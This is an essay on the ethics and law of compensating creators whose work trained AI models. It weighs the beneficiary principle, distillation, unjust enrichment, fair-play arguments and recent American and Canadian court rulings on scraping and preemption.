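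Laws sometimes treat goods as tainted in this way. *Wrongful Benefit & Arctic Drilling* (Cornell and Light, 2017) collects examples and separates duties that fall on the wrongdoer from duties that attach to the goods. The first kind applied in 1889, when a New York court refused to let Elmer Palmer inherit from the grandfather he had poisoned. The second kind applies to stolen property and to diamonds that have financed wars, which even an innocent buyer may have to refuse or give up.

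Unterreiner's *The Paradox of the Benefiting Samaritan* compares two further theories, by Tom Parr and Avia Pasternak. Parr argues that a gain is tainted if the wrongdoer intended the recipient to have it, because keeping it lets an immoral plan succeed. Butt has some sympathy with this. He thinks it would be harder still to justify keeping your money if your own mother had swapped the note to get you a free peacock. But Barry and Wiens point to the case of the tennis player Monica Seles. A man stabbed her during a match in 1993 to help her rival Steffi Graf return to the top of the rankings. It seems implausible that Graf owed Seles more than other players who gained from her absence did.

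Pasternak thinks choice matters most. Her example is a company that knowingly buys from a factory where the bosses violate workers' rights. The company could have refused, so if the factory can't pay what it owes the workers, the company may have to pay them more than it saved.

Unterreiner objects that people can choose to gain from injustice without doing anything wrong. For example, a newspaper that attacks an unjust president may attract many new readers. On Unterreiner's own theory, people act wrongly when they choose to take the gain and mainly intend to use the injustice to enrich themselves. This theory can excuse the newspaper, but it relies heavily on motives. The lawyers who sued Anthropic on behalf of authors earn fees only because Anthropic pirated books. Suppose one lawyer wanted justice for writers and a colleague on the same case mainly wanted the money. It would be odd if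 only the colleague had to hand over the fee.

| Account | When someone who gains from a wrong owes something | How much | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Butt | When one person's gain and another's loss both come directly from the wrong | At most the smaller of the gain and the unpaid loss | The victim |
| Barry and Wiens | When keeping the gain leaves the victim's claim unmet | It varies with the wrong and the gain, and falls if the beneficiary has already spent the money in good faith | The victim |
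| Goodin | When the gain is the fruit of a wrong | The gain, in whole or in part | The victim, or society if there is nobody to repay |
| Parr | When the wrongdoer meant the recipient to have the gain | The gain | Victims of injustice generally |
| Pasternak | When the person chose to take the gain; an unwilling recipient owes less | Possibly more than the gain | The victim |
| Unterreiner | When the person chose the gain and mainly sought personal enrichment | It varies with the person's motives | The victim, or another good cause |

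### Objections to the principle

Fullinwider holds that only the person who commits a wrong has to pay for it. On his view, paying your neighbour for your peacock would be generous, but nobody could demand it. He allows that people who knowingly and willingly profit from a wrong may be less than innocent. Butt answers that although you did not choose to receive the peacock, you do choose to keep the £1,000, and that choice can be wrong.

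Couto replies differently, by drawing on the law of strict liability, under which people can owe damages for harm they caused without any fault. In one example, Elisabeth pushes Betty in front of Adam's motorcycle and flees the country. Betty's injury makes her miss a final job interview, and Jennifer gets the job instead. Neither Adam nor Jennifer did anything wrong. Strict liability would require Adam to help Betty, and the beneficiary principle would require Jennifer to help her. Couto argues that people who accept certain arguments for Adam's duty have a strong reason to accept Jennifer's as well. Fullinwider's supporters can still say that neither of them owes Betty anything, but the comparison shows that a duty without fault is less strange than it sounds.

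Another objection, which Barry and Wiens attribute to Norbert Anwander and Fullinwider, is that the principle adds nothing to ordinary restitution. On this view, Susan has to return the car because it is John's, and her gain is irrelevant. Barry and Wiens reply with the law firm case, in which the promoted men hold nothing that belonged to the women. However, they agree with the critics that merely gaining from a wrong creates no duty. They think Susan's duty comes from prolonging the harm, so their account replaces Butt's principle as much as it defends it.

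Robert Huseby and Carl Knight object that the principle favours some victims arbitrarily. In an example from Parr, an embezzler takes equal sums from two people, puts one victim's money in a stranger's bank account and spends the other's on wine. If the stranger must repay only the person whose money arrived in the account, the other victim loses out only because of how the embezzler used the money.

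When the victim's own money is still there, the objection isn't very strong. Police who find one of two stolen bicycles return it to its owner rather than selling it and splitting the proceeds between the two victims. The objection is much stronger when a gain has no particular owner. Suppose two start-ups each pirate a different novelist's books, and one start-up becomes enormously valuable while the other goes bankrupt. The successful start-up's investors hold money that never belonged to either novelist, and it is hard to see why they should owe something to one and nothing to the other, when both suffered the same wrong. For gains of this kind, Goodin's general pool or Parr's payments to victims in general look fairer than Butt's payment from one beneficiary to one victim.

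### Shareholders and staff

If a developer pays contributors the £1 billion it owes them, the company is worth roughly £1 billion less, and its shareholders bear that loss. On Barry and Wiens's account, the shareholders would then owe nothing further, just as the men at the law firm owe nothing once the firm has compensated the women. So whether the authors who settled with Anthropic have any claim on its investors depends on whether the settlement fully compensated them for the wrong.

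The principle matters more when the money has left the company. Suppose an investor puts £1 million into a start-up that trains on pirated books, sells the shares for £50 million, and the start-up then collapses without paying any authors. Company law generally protects shareholders from a company's debts, so the authors can't sue the investor. Morally, though, the investor looks like Susan with her £3,000. The person who bought the shares paid full price and gained nothing, so under the principle only the investor would owe anything. The principle would also cover gains that the profit measure leaves out, because a developer can lose money every year while its early investors grow rich by selling shares.

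Only the part of the £49 million that came from the wrong would count. Most of it might come from good engineering or other buyers' enthusiasm for AI. Early investors are often not very innocent, since many discuss a company's plans with its founders and could ask where the data comes from. Goodin and Pasternak, in *Intending to Benefit from Wrongdoing*, argue that even people who can't avoid a gain do wrong if they intend, in certain ways, to profit from the wrongdoing.

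A nurse whose pension fund holds a few shares in the same company probably doesn't know she owns them. On Parr's theory this makes little difference. Companies generally aim to raise returns for their shareholders, as Unterreiner notes, so the nurse's gain is as much an intended result as the founder's. That seems to be a fault in the theory. Knowing about the wrong and being able to do something about it are better reasons for asking more of the founder than of the nurse.

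Staff who chose the pirated books took part in the wrong, so they are answerable for it even without the beneficiary principle. The company's cook took no part, and the victims have no claim on the cook's wages, which are payment for work, like money that Bill already owed Susan. Stock is a harder case. If the cook accepted £10,000 of shares as part of a year's pay and they are now worth £400,000, the cook earned the first £10,000 by cooking, but the other £390,000 is the same kind of gain as an investor's.

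The cook may also have spent the money. The law recognises a defence called change of position for people who innocently arrange their lives around money that turns out not to be theirs. Barry and Wiens discuss it using another version of the driveway example. A forged note tells you that the new paving is a present from a friend, so you spend the $2,000 you had saved for a driveway on a holiday. They think you still owe your neighbour something, perhaps as much as you would have spent on the holiday if you had paid for the driveway yourself. A cook who has put the money into a house might likewise owe a little. Butt's weaker version gives a more sensible answer here than talk of debts. It would be good of the cook to give something to a writers' hardship fund, but not giving deserves very little blame.

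### Suppliers and customers

Chip makers and power companies have earned a great deal from AI developers, and some of that money came from products that relied on other people's work. But they delivered something of equal value in return. Barry and Wiens imagine that Bill steals John's car, and John then buys Susan's car after seeing her advertisement. Susan would not have made the sale without the theft, but she owes John nothing for it. The same is true of a company that sells a developer electricity at the usual price.

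A supplier that also owns shares in the developer is in the same position as other investors for its gains from those shares. Microsoft, for example, supplies OpenAI with computing and owns part of it. A supplier that did some of the copying, like the company that sold ROSS its training memos, is a participant.

A developer that trained only on licensed pictures may also gain, by winning customers who are nervous about its competitors' lawsuits. Barry and Wiens discuss a similar case, in which one company buys another to reduce competition and a third company gains customers as a result. They think we can't tell whether the third company owes anything until we know whose rights, if anyone's, the takeover violated. The developer's case is easier, because its extra sales don't prolong anybody's wrong and they reward it for the behaviour that critics wanted from its competitors.

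Customers are the largest group, and they usually save a little money or time. The philosopher Thomas Pogge argues that people in rich countries who buy cheap clothes take advantage of the injustice done to the textile workers. Barry and Wiens agree that these shoppers owe the workers something, even if they don't know about the conditions. The price is low because the workers' fair claims on the labour market remain unmet. Shoppers could pay compensation or press for reform.

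Barry and Wiens's argument fits the hired data workers closely. A user who benefits from the Kenyan workers' labelling could reasonably support better pay for such work. The argument fits authors less well, because it depends on a fair claim that the market ignores, and whether authors have such a claim against training is disputed.

Businesses that use AI to replace creators have gained more. Suppose a magazine used to pay an illustrator £500 for each cover and now generates the covers with Midjourney. Whether its saving is a gain from a wrong depends on whether training on unlicensed pictures made Midjourney good enough to replace her. If Midjourney would have been just as good trained only on licensed pictures, she would have lost the work anyway. Her loss then comes from competition, like the weavers' loss to power looms, and the magazine has not gained from a wrong. If Midjourney could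 replace her only because of the unlicensed pictures, the magazine has gained from the wrong she complains of, and Pasternak would treat a magazine that knew this as harshly as the company that buys from the factory.

### Models that learn from other models

Developers often train a new model on the outputs of an existing one, a method called distillation. The existing model answers a large number of questions, and the new one learns to produce similar answers. This can give a developer a good model for much less than it would cost to build one from scratch.

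A developer that distils its own earlier model is still the party that did the original copying. Another company that distils the same model may never have copied a book. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros*, worry that such a company will escape all responsibility. In their scenario, the first model trains on copyrighted books, and its developer filters obvious copies out of its answers. A second model trains on those answers, and a third trains on the second's. The third model's sentences may not resemble any book, leaving an author who sues with no similar text to point to.

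Mukherjee and Chang propose a remedy based on a rule from American criminal procedure. If the police search a house illegally, prosecutors generally can't use what they find or any further evidence it leads to, which lawyers call "fruit of the poisonous tree". Under the proposal, a court would first have to find that the original developer's training broke copyright law. Any later model that mainly derives from that one would then be presumed tainted. Its developer could rebut the presumption by proving that the model had an independent, lawful source of training data, or by rebuilding it or removing the effects of the tainted material. Otherwise a court could restrict the model, award royalties or profits, or in exceptional cases order its destruction.

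Copyright law currently has no such rule. The legal scholar Mark Lemley has warned that a strict version could punish valuable products that do not themselves infringe. He proposes that courts consider the wrongdoer's state of mind, how easily the infringement could be detected, and how much the final product added. Mukherjee and Chang reply that these questions become unanswerable after several generations of models. But how much a later developer added matters morally, even if it is hard to determine. A company that takes a few thousand practice answers from an older model owes less than one that copies most of that model's abilities. The proposed presumption would classify a model as either mainly derived or not, although judges could still vary the remedy.

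Under Barry and Wiens's test, Susan can keep her present if John gets his money back from Bill. Likewise, a later developer would owe the authors nothing if the first developer had compensated them in full. But that payment would not rebut Mukherjee and Chang's presumption, because their ways to rebut it concern only where a model came from and whether its developer has cleaned it.

A company that distils a famous chatbot is unlikely to be an innocent beneficiary, because it chose its source and the lawsuits are public. On Pasternak's view, it might owe authors more than it saved by distilling if the original developer fails to pay them. A student who downloads an openly published model and adapts it for a thesis has also chosen to use it, but has gained little and earned nothing. On Unterreiner's view, the student has done nothing wrong.

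In January 2025, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had distilled its models. OpenAI's terms of service forbid customers from using its outputs to build competing models, and Anthropic has a similar rule. Many writers and artists found OpenAI's complaint absurd, because OpenAI had trained on their work without asking.

Whether it is absurd for OpenAI to complain about DeepSeek depends on what the complaint is. If OpenAI objects that DeepSeek learned from its outputs without permission, it can't also appeal to the freedom to learn that defenders of AI training claim, since anyone with an account can read a chatbot's answers. Complaining that DeepSeek profited from OpenAI's expensive work and paid too little for it would be just as inconsistent, because Davidson makes the same free-riding complaint about Midjourney's use of artists' work.

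A developer is more consistent if it complains about a broken agreement. A customer who opens an account accepts the terms, whereas someone who reads an open web page usually accepts nothing, so a developer can hold that training on open web pages is permissible and that breaking a contract is not. Breach of contract is also the developer's natural legal argument, because American copyright law doesn't protect text without a human author. But a developer can make this argument consistently only if it kept to other people's terms. If it downloaded pirated books, or if its programs ignored robots.txt or posed as other companies' programs, it broke the kind of rule it now wants its customers to obey.

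Developers could also appeal to the reasoning in the ROSS case, arguing that a distilled chatbot competes directly with the chatbot it learned from, whereas a chatbot doesn't do the same job as a novel. The argument works fairly well against novelists but badly against news organisations and picture agencies, whose customers can now get a summary or a picture from an AI system instead.

Stealing from a burglar is still theft, and DeepSeek would likewise not be entitled to break OpenAI's terms merely because OpenAI had ignored other people's wishes. It is harder to decide who should receive any money OpenAI recovers. Unterreiner imagines a gangster who leaves his profits in trust for his granddaughter, which his lawyer then steals. The lawyer has no right to the money, but the gangster's victims have a better claim to it than the granddaughter does. OpenAI has a stronger claim than the granddaughter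 because much of its models' value comes from its own engineering. But if OpenAI wronged contributors and hasn't paid them, they should receive part of any money it recovers from a company that distilled its models.

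## Can developers owe payment if they did nothing wrong?

If training a model on other people's work wrongs nobody, and the developer obtained all its training data lawfully, the beneficiary principle does not apply. But the developer might still owe contributors money for unjust enrichment. Banks use the same kind of claim to recover a mistaken payment from someone who did nothing wrong.

To claim restitution from a developer that did nothing wrong, contributors would have to show that the developer gained something, gained it at their expense, and has no good reason to keep it. The first is fairly easy to show, since a developer that pays nothing for training data has at least saved the price of it, but the other two are harder.

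### Wrongful, rightful and unjust gains

Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan sort gains by how the recipient came to have them. A gain is wrongful if it comes from a crime or another wrong, such as an inheritance from a grandfather the heir poisoned, and courts may then take away the whole profit. A gain is rightful if the recipient paid for it or the giver gave up the chance to be paid, for example by making a gift or volunteering. Unjust enrichment in the narrow sense falls between these two categories, where the recipient did nothing wrong but has no right to the gain.

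In their example, a man called Bob faints in the street, and Dr. Alice, who is passing, saves his life. Bob has done nothing wrong, but he owes Alice her usual fee because she didn't mean to treat him for free and couldn't discuss payment while he was unconscious. The fee reflects her work, not the value of his life, and he or his estate would owe it even if he had died. An Arkansas court ruled this way in 1907, in favour of two doctors who had operated on an unconscious man after a streetcar accident. Bob would owe nothing if a passer-by with no medical training had revived him, because courts assume that amateurs help without expecting payment.

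Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan think AI developers are in Bob's position. They accept that copyright law governs the collection of a dataset, which involves copying, and the model's output, which may reproduce somebody's work. But they argue that training itself copies nothing, and that a trained model is more like a new author than a new edition of old books. So in their view the gain from training isn't wrongful, but it isn't rightful either, because developers didn't pay and contributors never gave up the chance of payment.

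Alice was acting for Bob when she treated him, whereas a novelist writes for readers and the developer finds the book later. The comparison is more useful for explaining why nobody agreed on a price. In 2015, a blogger could not have bargained over a use that hardly anyone had imagined. By 2023, developers could have approached newspapers to negotiate, and some did. The excuse that nobody could bargain is therefore much more convincing for small contributors than for large publishers.

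### Why a duty to pay and not a right to refuse

In a 1972 article, Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed described two ways the law can protect what belongs to you. Under a property rule, anyone who wants your house has to persuade you to sell it. Under a liability rule, someone can take your property without your agreement but must pay a price that a court or official sets, as when a government takes part of your garden for a road.

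Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan worry about what would happen under a property rule. If judges decide that training infringes copyright, a single author could ask for an order to stop it, and American law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each work that somebody deliberately infringes. If judges decide that training is fair use, authors get nothing. Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan think this would eventually hurt AI too, because fewer people would write for a living and models would have to learn from other models' output, which makes them worse. Under a liability rule, developers could keep training as long as they paid.

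Calabresi and Melamed recommended liability rules where bargaining costs too much, and a developer would have to bargain with millions of people. Under such a rule, a court would order the developer to pay the fee that the two sides would have agreed on. Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan add that this fee must be low enough for training to continue, since otherwise there would have been no deal. That favours the developer, because in a real negotiation the author could have refused. Their fear that copyright claims would end AI development also looks exaggerated now, since Anthropic has kept releasing models after its settlement over pirated books.

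A fee doesn't address objections that aren't about money. One creative worker whom Kyi and colleagues interviewed would be furious if a far-right group made pictures with a model trained on that person's work. Under a liability rule, this person would be paid but could not refuse the use of their work.

Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan see another advantage in unjust enrichment. Copyright protection is territorial, so a strict American ruling would mostly burden American developers. Courts in many countries enforce each other's judgments, so a court order to repay an unjust gain can reach a foreign company in its home country. But a court may refuse to enforce a judgment that offends its own country's public policy, and a court in a country that expressly permits AI training might well refuse on that ground.

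### Li and Lee's version

Li and Lee (2026), in *Unjust enrichment as a remedy for AI's unauthorised use of protected data*, reach a similar conclusion under English law. They add a fourth question, whether the defendant has a defence. English law also requires the claimant to name a recognised reason why the gain is unfair, such as a mistake, a failed exchange or a lack of consent, rather than argue generally that it is unfair.

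Li and Lee rely mainly on mistake and lack of consent. A Facebook user who accepted Meta's terms without realising that Meta might train AI on the posts made a mistake, and a novelist whose book went into a dataset never consented. The argument from mistake has a serious weakness, because English courts distinguish between a false belief about the facts and a failure to predict the future. Someone who posted holiday photographs in 2012 had no false belief about AI training at the time. Lack of consent covers too much, because it also applies to reviewers who quote novels and restaurants that copy each other's ideas. A contributor would still have to explain why AI training needed consent, which is the dispute that unjust enrichment was supposed to avoid.

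Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan argue that a developer could win on fair use and still owe a fee for training. Li and Lee, by contrast, think fair use could be a defence to both kinds of claim, because it would give the developer a legal basis for keeping the gain. They treat open licences and valid terms of service the same way.

The law can permit an act and still require payment for it. In 1910 a Minnesota court found that a ship's crew had acted properly by keeping the ship tied to a dock during a storm, but it made the shipowner pay $500 for the damage to the dock. However, the dock's owner had suffered visible damage, and fair use exists largely so that people can use parts of each other's work without paying. On the legal point, Li and Lee's view is more convincing.

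They are less convincing when they say claimants could recover profits larger than their own losses without proving wrongdoing. Courts usually reserve that remedy for wrongdoers. Bob owes Alice a doctor's fee for saving his life, not a share of everything he earns afterward. Contributors who don't allege wrongdoing should expect the smaller sum.

### Benefits that nobody ordered

In the 1770s the philosopher David Hume rented his house in Edinburgh to James Boswell, who sublet it. The subtenant had a builder repair it without asking Hume, and the builder billed Hume, arguing that the house had needed the repairs. Hume refused to pay. He said that, on that principle, the builder could go through every house in Edinburgh, repair whatever he liked and charge the owners. The court made Hume pay, but many people think he had the better argument.

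Hume's objection protects people from having to buy things they didn't choose. It doesn't help a developer much, because the developer wrote programs to find the material.

A developer could answer that it wanted the material only because it was free, and would not have paid anything for it. This is probably true of most people's holiday photographs. It is much harder to believe about newspapers and books, since several developers now pay to license them.

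### The neighbour's security cameras

Another objection starts from an example in Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan's own argument. A homeowner's security cameras also frighten burglars away from the houses next door, but the neighbours owe her nothing. Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan explain that she gave up any claim to payment because she knew the neighbours would benefit, could have asked them to share the cost, and went ahead anyway. Authors whose work was used to train AI didn't know about the training, so they didn't give up their claim.

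But suppose the homeowner didn't know her cameras covered the neighbours' doors. Most people would still think it absurd for her to bill them, so what she knew can't be the whole explanation.

In *Edinburgh and District Tramways Co Ltd v Courtenay* (1908), an advertising firm paid to display advertisements on trams and supplied the boards that held them. When the tramway company bought new trams that already had suitable boards, the firm saved money, and the company asked it to pay. The Scottish court rejected the claim because the company had lost nothing by providing the benefit. One of the judges, Lord Dunedin, observed that a man who heats his house may also warm his neighbour's, but can't charge the neighbour for part of his coal bill.

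The second test poses a more serious difficulty for authors. A novelist would have written the same book, at the same cost, if nobody had ever built a language model. Li and Lee reply that she lost the licence fee she could have charged. But she lost a fee only if the developer had to pay one, which is what they need to prove. Translators who have lost customers to a model trained on their translations have a stronger case, because they can point to lost income without assuming a right to a fee.

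### Did contributors give their work away?

Many contributors put their work online for anyone to read, so a developer can argue that it merely accepted a gift. Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan give three replies. First, someone other than the creator often uploaded the work. Second, an author who publishes for readers hasn't agreed to every commercial use, least of all one that may put the author out of business. Third, nobody can waive payment for a use that nobody has thought of. They accept that creators let humans learn from their work for free, which answers Shoemaker's worry that every painter would owe money to every earlier painter.

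The reply about unforeseen uses is the strongest, but it gets weaker every year, because anyone who starts a blog in 2026 knows that developers will probably scrape it. By Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan's reasoning about the cameras, a blogger who goes ahead anyway has given up any claim to payment.

Notices against AI training could matter here, even though they don't keep programs out, because a site owner who posts one isn't giving the work away. According to the Canadian lawyer Sookman (2025), in *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling*, a New York judge compared a robots.txt file to a "keep off the grass" sign because a program can simply ignore it. He therefore held that ignoring one doesn't break the law against bypassing technical locks.

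Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan would pay professionals and mostly leave out amateurs, on the same principle that entitles Dr. Alice to a fee but not the passer-by. This would make the scheme much cheaper to run, but the division is rough. An amateur photographer who happily shows pictures to strangers might still charge an advertising agency for them. Everyone Kyi and colleagues interviewed wanted compensation for the use of their work in training, though some minded less about work they had done for an employer because they felt less attached to it. These interviews are weak evidence of what people had agreed to before they learned about the use.

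Wikipedia's editors have gone further than staying silent, because their licence permits free reuse. It mainly requires reusers to give credit and share adapted versions on the same terms. In effect, the editors have agreed in writing that reusers owe them no money.

Many volunteers still feel cheated. *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons* (2026) predicts that vast numbers of contributors to projects like Wikipedia would think it unjust for AI companies to use their work for free, even if courts allowed it. The writer Molly White describes this feeling in her essay *Wait, not like that*. Her examples include a nature photographer who releases a wildlife picture for anyone to use and then finds it in a collection of NFTs, a kind of digital collectible, and a programmer who sees a huge company rely on free code and give nothing back.

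White nevertheless advises against stricter licences. No licence can rule out every use its author would dislike and still leave the work free for everyone else, and developers have trained on fully protected works anyway. If a child learns from ChatGPT how compound interest works, the Wikipedia editor who explained it has achieved what they wanted.

Regretting a gift doesn't by itself entitle you to payment. If you give an old painting to a charity shop and a dealer buys it for £5 and sells it for £50,000, you have no claim on the dealer. But a gift made for a particular purpose can sometimes be reclaimed if that purpose fails. In many American states, a person who gives an engagement ring can get it back if the wedding never happens. Wikipedia's editors gave their work so that everyone could have free knowledge, and a chatbot that spreads this knowledge serves that purpose. But White fears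 that chatbots will ruin Wikipedia. Developers' programs put a heavy load on its servers, and answers without links leave readers unaware of a project they could join or support. If enough visitors and donors disappear, the purpose of the gift will fail.

White wants developers to give credit and to pay for the load they put on servers. Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, already sells companies a high-volume data service called Wikimedia Enterprise. A developer could reasonably owe Wikipedia credit and payment for that load even though the editors gave up any fee for their articles.

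### Fair play and the public address system

Philosophers have another argument that people can owe payment without having done wrong or made a contract. In 1955 H. L. A. Hart suggested that people can owe something simply because they share in the benefits of other people's cooperation, and John Rawls developed the idea. Arneson sets out the combined version in *Patching up and tearing apart the Hart-Rawls Principle of Fairness*. If people run a just scheme that benefits them all, and follow rules that limit what each may do, those who enjoy the benefits owe it to the others to follow the rules too. Philosophers have mostly used this to explain why citizens should obey the law, even if they never agreed to it.

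In a town where tram passengers buy tickets on trust and nobody checks, one extra passenger costs the trams almost nothing, but someone who never buys a ticket is a free rider and treats the others unfairly. The free-rider argument avoids the difficulty about the advertising boards because it doesn't require that the benefit cost the provider anything extra.

Robert Nozick attacked the principle in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagines that your neighbours find a public address system and use it to entertain the neighbourhood. They assign each of 365 adults, including you, a day to play records, read the news and tell funny stories. For 138 days everyone does their part, and you sometimes open your window to listen. Nozick thinks you needn't give up your day when it comes, because you never agreed to the plan and might prefer a free day to a year of broadcasts.

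Defenders of fair play usually answer that people must have accepted the benefits, not merely received them, to owe anything. *Fairness Obligations and Non-acceptance of Benefits* lists Rawls and Ronald Dworkin among those who require acceptance. According to *Acceptance, Fairness, and Political Obligation*, one influential reading is that people accept a benefit when they take it "willingly and knowingly". Nozick's listener could hardly avoid hearing the loudspeakers, but a developer sends out programs to collect the work, stores it and spends millions of dollars on computing to learn from it. The developer is more like a neighbour who records every broadcast and sells the recordings in the next town. Far fewer people would defend that neighbour's refusal to take a turn.

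Nozick also replies that people can't hand out benefits and then demand payment. The neighbours could have announced on the first day that anyone who sold recordings had to take a turn. If they said nothing, the seller may be mean without owing them anything. This reply has some force against claims by forum posters who set no conditions, but less against claims by Wikipedia, whose licence does set conditions.

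The principle also applies only where there is an actual cooperative scheme. Wikipedia is one, because its editors follow common rules, give up their time and benefit from one another's work. Programmers who answer strangers' questions on a forum, expecting others to answer theirs, come close to having one. Novelists don't have one, because they write separately and compete for readers, so a developer that trains on their books isn't refusing to do its share of a joint effort. Fair play therefore favours volunteers, whereas Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan's version of unjust enrichment favours professionals.

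A developer that uses Wikipedia would seem to do its part under fair play if it pays for its traffic, names its sources and perhaps helps to recruit editors. Most people who read Wikipedia never edit it or give money, and nobody calls them free riders, because the rules allow anyone to read it. A developer can say that it is one more reader, but an ordinary reader doesn't burden the servers, and the rules require anyone who republishes articles to give credit. Fair play gives individual editors no claim to a fee for each article.

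*AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons* judges developers more severely. It calls them "incomparable defectors", meaning that they take from a shared resource on an unmatched scale without doing their share to maintain it. Company leaders hope for trillions of dollars in revenue, while the paper estimates that contributors will receive an amount in the low billions, most of it from Anthropic's settlement. The paper also considers a kinder comparison, with companies that sell fertiliser. Models help people produce more, and some of the results, including new mathematics, become available to all. But a fertiliser company doesn't make its product from farmers' crops, so the comparison leaves out what contributors supplied.

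### Why American courts have mostly rejected the claim

In the United States, state law governs unjust enrichment, while federal law governs copyright. Section 301 of the Copyright Act preempts (displaces) a state claim if the claim concerns the kind of work that copyright covers and asserts a right equivalent to one that copyright grants. A claim can survive if it has an "extra element" that makes it different in kind from a complaint about copying.

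Most claims against AI companies have failed this test. Sookman reports that Ziff Davis, the publisher of CNET and Mashable, argued that OpenAI had unjustly enriched itself by training on its articles. In December 2025 Judge Sidney Stein held that copyright law displaced the claim, following earlier rulings in favour of Stability AI and the code-hosting site GitHub. In March 2025 a group of YouTube creators suing OpenAI did not contest the dismissal of their unjust enrichment claim, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Gets State Claims Cut From YouTubers' Copyright Lawsuit* (2025). State law can displace these claims too. Li and Lee report that when two voice actors sued Lovo, which had trained a speech generator on their voices, the judge held that New York's law on the commercial use of people's identities displaced their unjust enrichment claim.

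Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan expected this objection. They answer that training involves no copying, so a claim about training can't be equivalent to a copyright claim. They are also encouraged by a 2022 appeal in which Genius, a song lyrics website, accused Google of taking its transcriptions. Genius lost, but they think it might have won if it had written more in its complaint about the time and labour it had invested.

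Judge Stein's later ruling is a bad sign for this argument, which also has a deeper problem. The federal appeals court in New York has held that section 301 covers more than copyright protects. A state generally can't create a copyright-like right in the facts and ideas inside a book, even though copyright leaves them free. If training takes only those, a state may still be unable to require payment for it. The rule is sensible because Congress decided which uses of a book should be free, and that decision would mean little if state courts could require payment for them. *Shadow Derivatives*, an essay in the *Texas Law Review*, similarly argues that courts should hesitate before letting companies use contracts to control the kind of learning that copyright law deliberately leaves open.

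The main exception is Reddit's case against Anthropic, which made no copyright claim. Reddit sued in a California state court in June 2025, alleging that Anthropic had scraped its users' posts to train Claude. Anthropic moved the case to federal court and argued that there was "no qualitative difference" between Reddit's claims and copyright claims, as Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Tries to Keep Reddit Scraping Row in Federal Court* reports. Judge Trina Thompson disagreed in March 2026 and sent the case back to state court. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Northern District of California Court Holds State Tort and Contract Claims Not Preempted* (2026), she found that Reddit's claims went beyond copyright because they alleged that Anthropic had bypassed technical safeguards, broken Reddit's rules on access and misrepresented what it was doing. She did not decide whether the allegations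 were true or whether Anthropic owed anything.

The ruling helps developers' critics less than it may seem to. Reddit's claim survived because Reddit accused Anthropic of misconduct that went beyond using the posts. A contributor who says that a developer behaved properly but should still pay can't make a similar accusation. Reddit also sued for itself, so the people who wrote the posts wouldn't automatically receive any of the money. Other judges may not follow Thompson. In a case about X, formerly Twitter, the same federal district court held that copyright law displaced contract and tort claims against a company that scraped and sold data, as the law firm Davis Polk explains.

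Courts outside the United States may be more receptive. English law has no general rule of this kind, and Li and Lee say that a claimant can sue for unjust enrichment alongside copyright infringement. In Ontario, the Toronto Star and other publishers are suing OpenAI for unjust enrichment, among other things. Section 301 doesn't apply in Canada, so a judge there may have to decide whether a developer that trains on other people's articles has a good reason to keep the gain.

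## Does a debt arise if each person lost little or nothing?

The Edinburgh tramway company lost its case because the benefit it provided had cost it nothing. A developer can similarly argue that almost every contributor lost little or nothing. Copying a restaurant review leaves the original in place, and its writer probably never noticed. Even a novelist may have lost only a licence fee that she never expected to receive. Losing nothing, or a fraction of a penny, seems a poor reason to demand money.

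This objection depends on the principle that people who have lost nothing have no claim, and on the factual assumption that contributors have lost little or nothing. Philosophers and judges have found counterexamples to the principle. Economists have been testing the assumption, which looks true of most contributors but not all.

### A nap in your bed

The legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein imagines a stranger who gets into your house while you are at work, without damaging the lock, and takes a nap in your bed. The stranger brings clean bedding, does not wear out the mattress, and leaves before you come home. You have lost nothing, and you will never know unless somebody tells you. Most people think the stranger has still wronged you. Ripstein argues that this is because you decide what happens in your house, and the stranger used it without asking.

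Courts take a similar view of land. In *Dougherty v. Stepp*, an 1835 North Carolina case reprinted in *Intentionally Inflicted Physical Harms*, a man went onto someone else's unfenced land with a surveyor and measured part of it, claiming it as his own. He marked no trees and cut no bushes, and the trial judge told the jury that this was not a trespass. The appeal court held that every unauthorised entry is a trespass, and that the damage only affects how much the intruder has to pay.

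So a developer can't defeat a claim just by showing that the contributor lost nothing. You lost nothing in the van example either, and the £80 still seemed reasonable to ask for. But Ripstein's nap example assumes that you have a right to keep strangers out of your bedroom. Goetze and Shoemaker disagree about whether authors have a similar right over training, and the example doesn't help decide between them, because an author who publishes a book has already invited strangers to read it.

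Owners can't always object to harmless uses of their property, either. Protesters and advertisers sometimes project words or pictures onto other people's buildings. *Property and Projection*, an article in the *Harvard Law Review*, describes two cases in which the owners sued and lost, because light is intangible and had done the buildings no economic harm. Training on a published novel is more like the projections than the nap, since it takes up no space and the author can still sell the book. The nap is a better comparison for material that was never public. Training a model on your private messages would wrong you even if no user ever saw them.

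The copyright scholar Wendy Gordon has questioned how far copying should resemble trespass. Someone who crosses a boundary is often liable even if the crossing did more good than harm, except in emergencies such as sheltering from a storm. Negligence law requires harm, so a careless driver who hits nobody owes nothing. In her 2008 lecture *Harmless Use*, Gordon explored what would happen if copyright worked more like negligence. Under such a law, most contributors would have no claim, and the rest would have to prove their losses from the copying.

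### A thousand torturers

Perhaps contributors did lose something, but too little to notice. The philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes a case with effects this small. A thousand torturers have a thousand victims, who start the day in mild pain. In one version, each torturer turns up a single victim's dial a thousand times. The victim can't feel the difference between one setting and the next, but ends the day in agony. In the other version, each torturer presses a button that turns up every victim's dial by one setting. The victims end the day in the same agony, but no torturer has made anybody's pain noticeably worse.

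Parfit thinks these torturers act as wrongly as the others. He concludes that we should ask both what an act does on its own and whether it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. The philosopher Shrader-Frechette (1987) agrees that we shouldn't ignore imperceptible harms to large numbers of people, but finds Parfit's three main arguments for this highly questionable.

Parfit's example shows that effects too small to feel can matter, because together they leave his victims in agony. It doesn't help most contributors' case for restitution, though. People whose holiday photographs went into a dataset are no worse off than before, so there are no losses to add up, however many people contributed.

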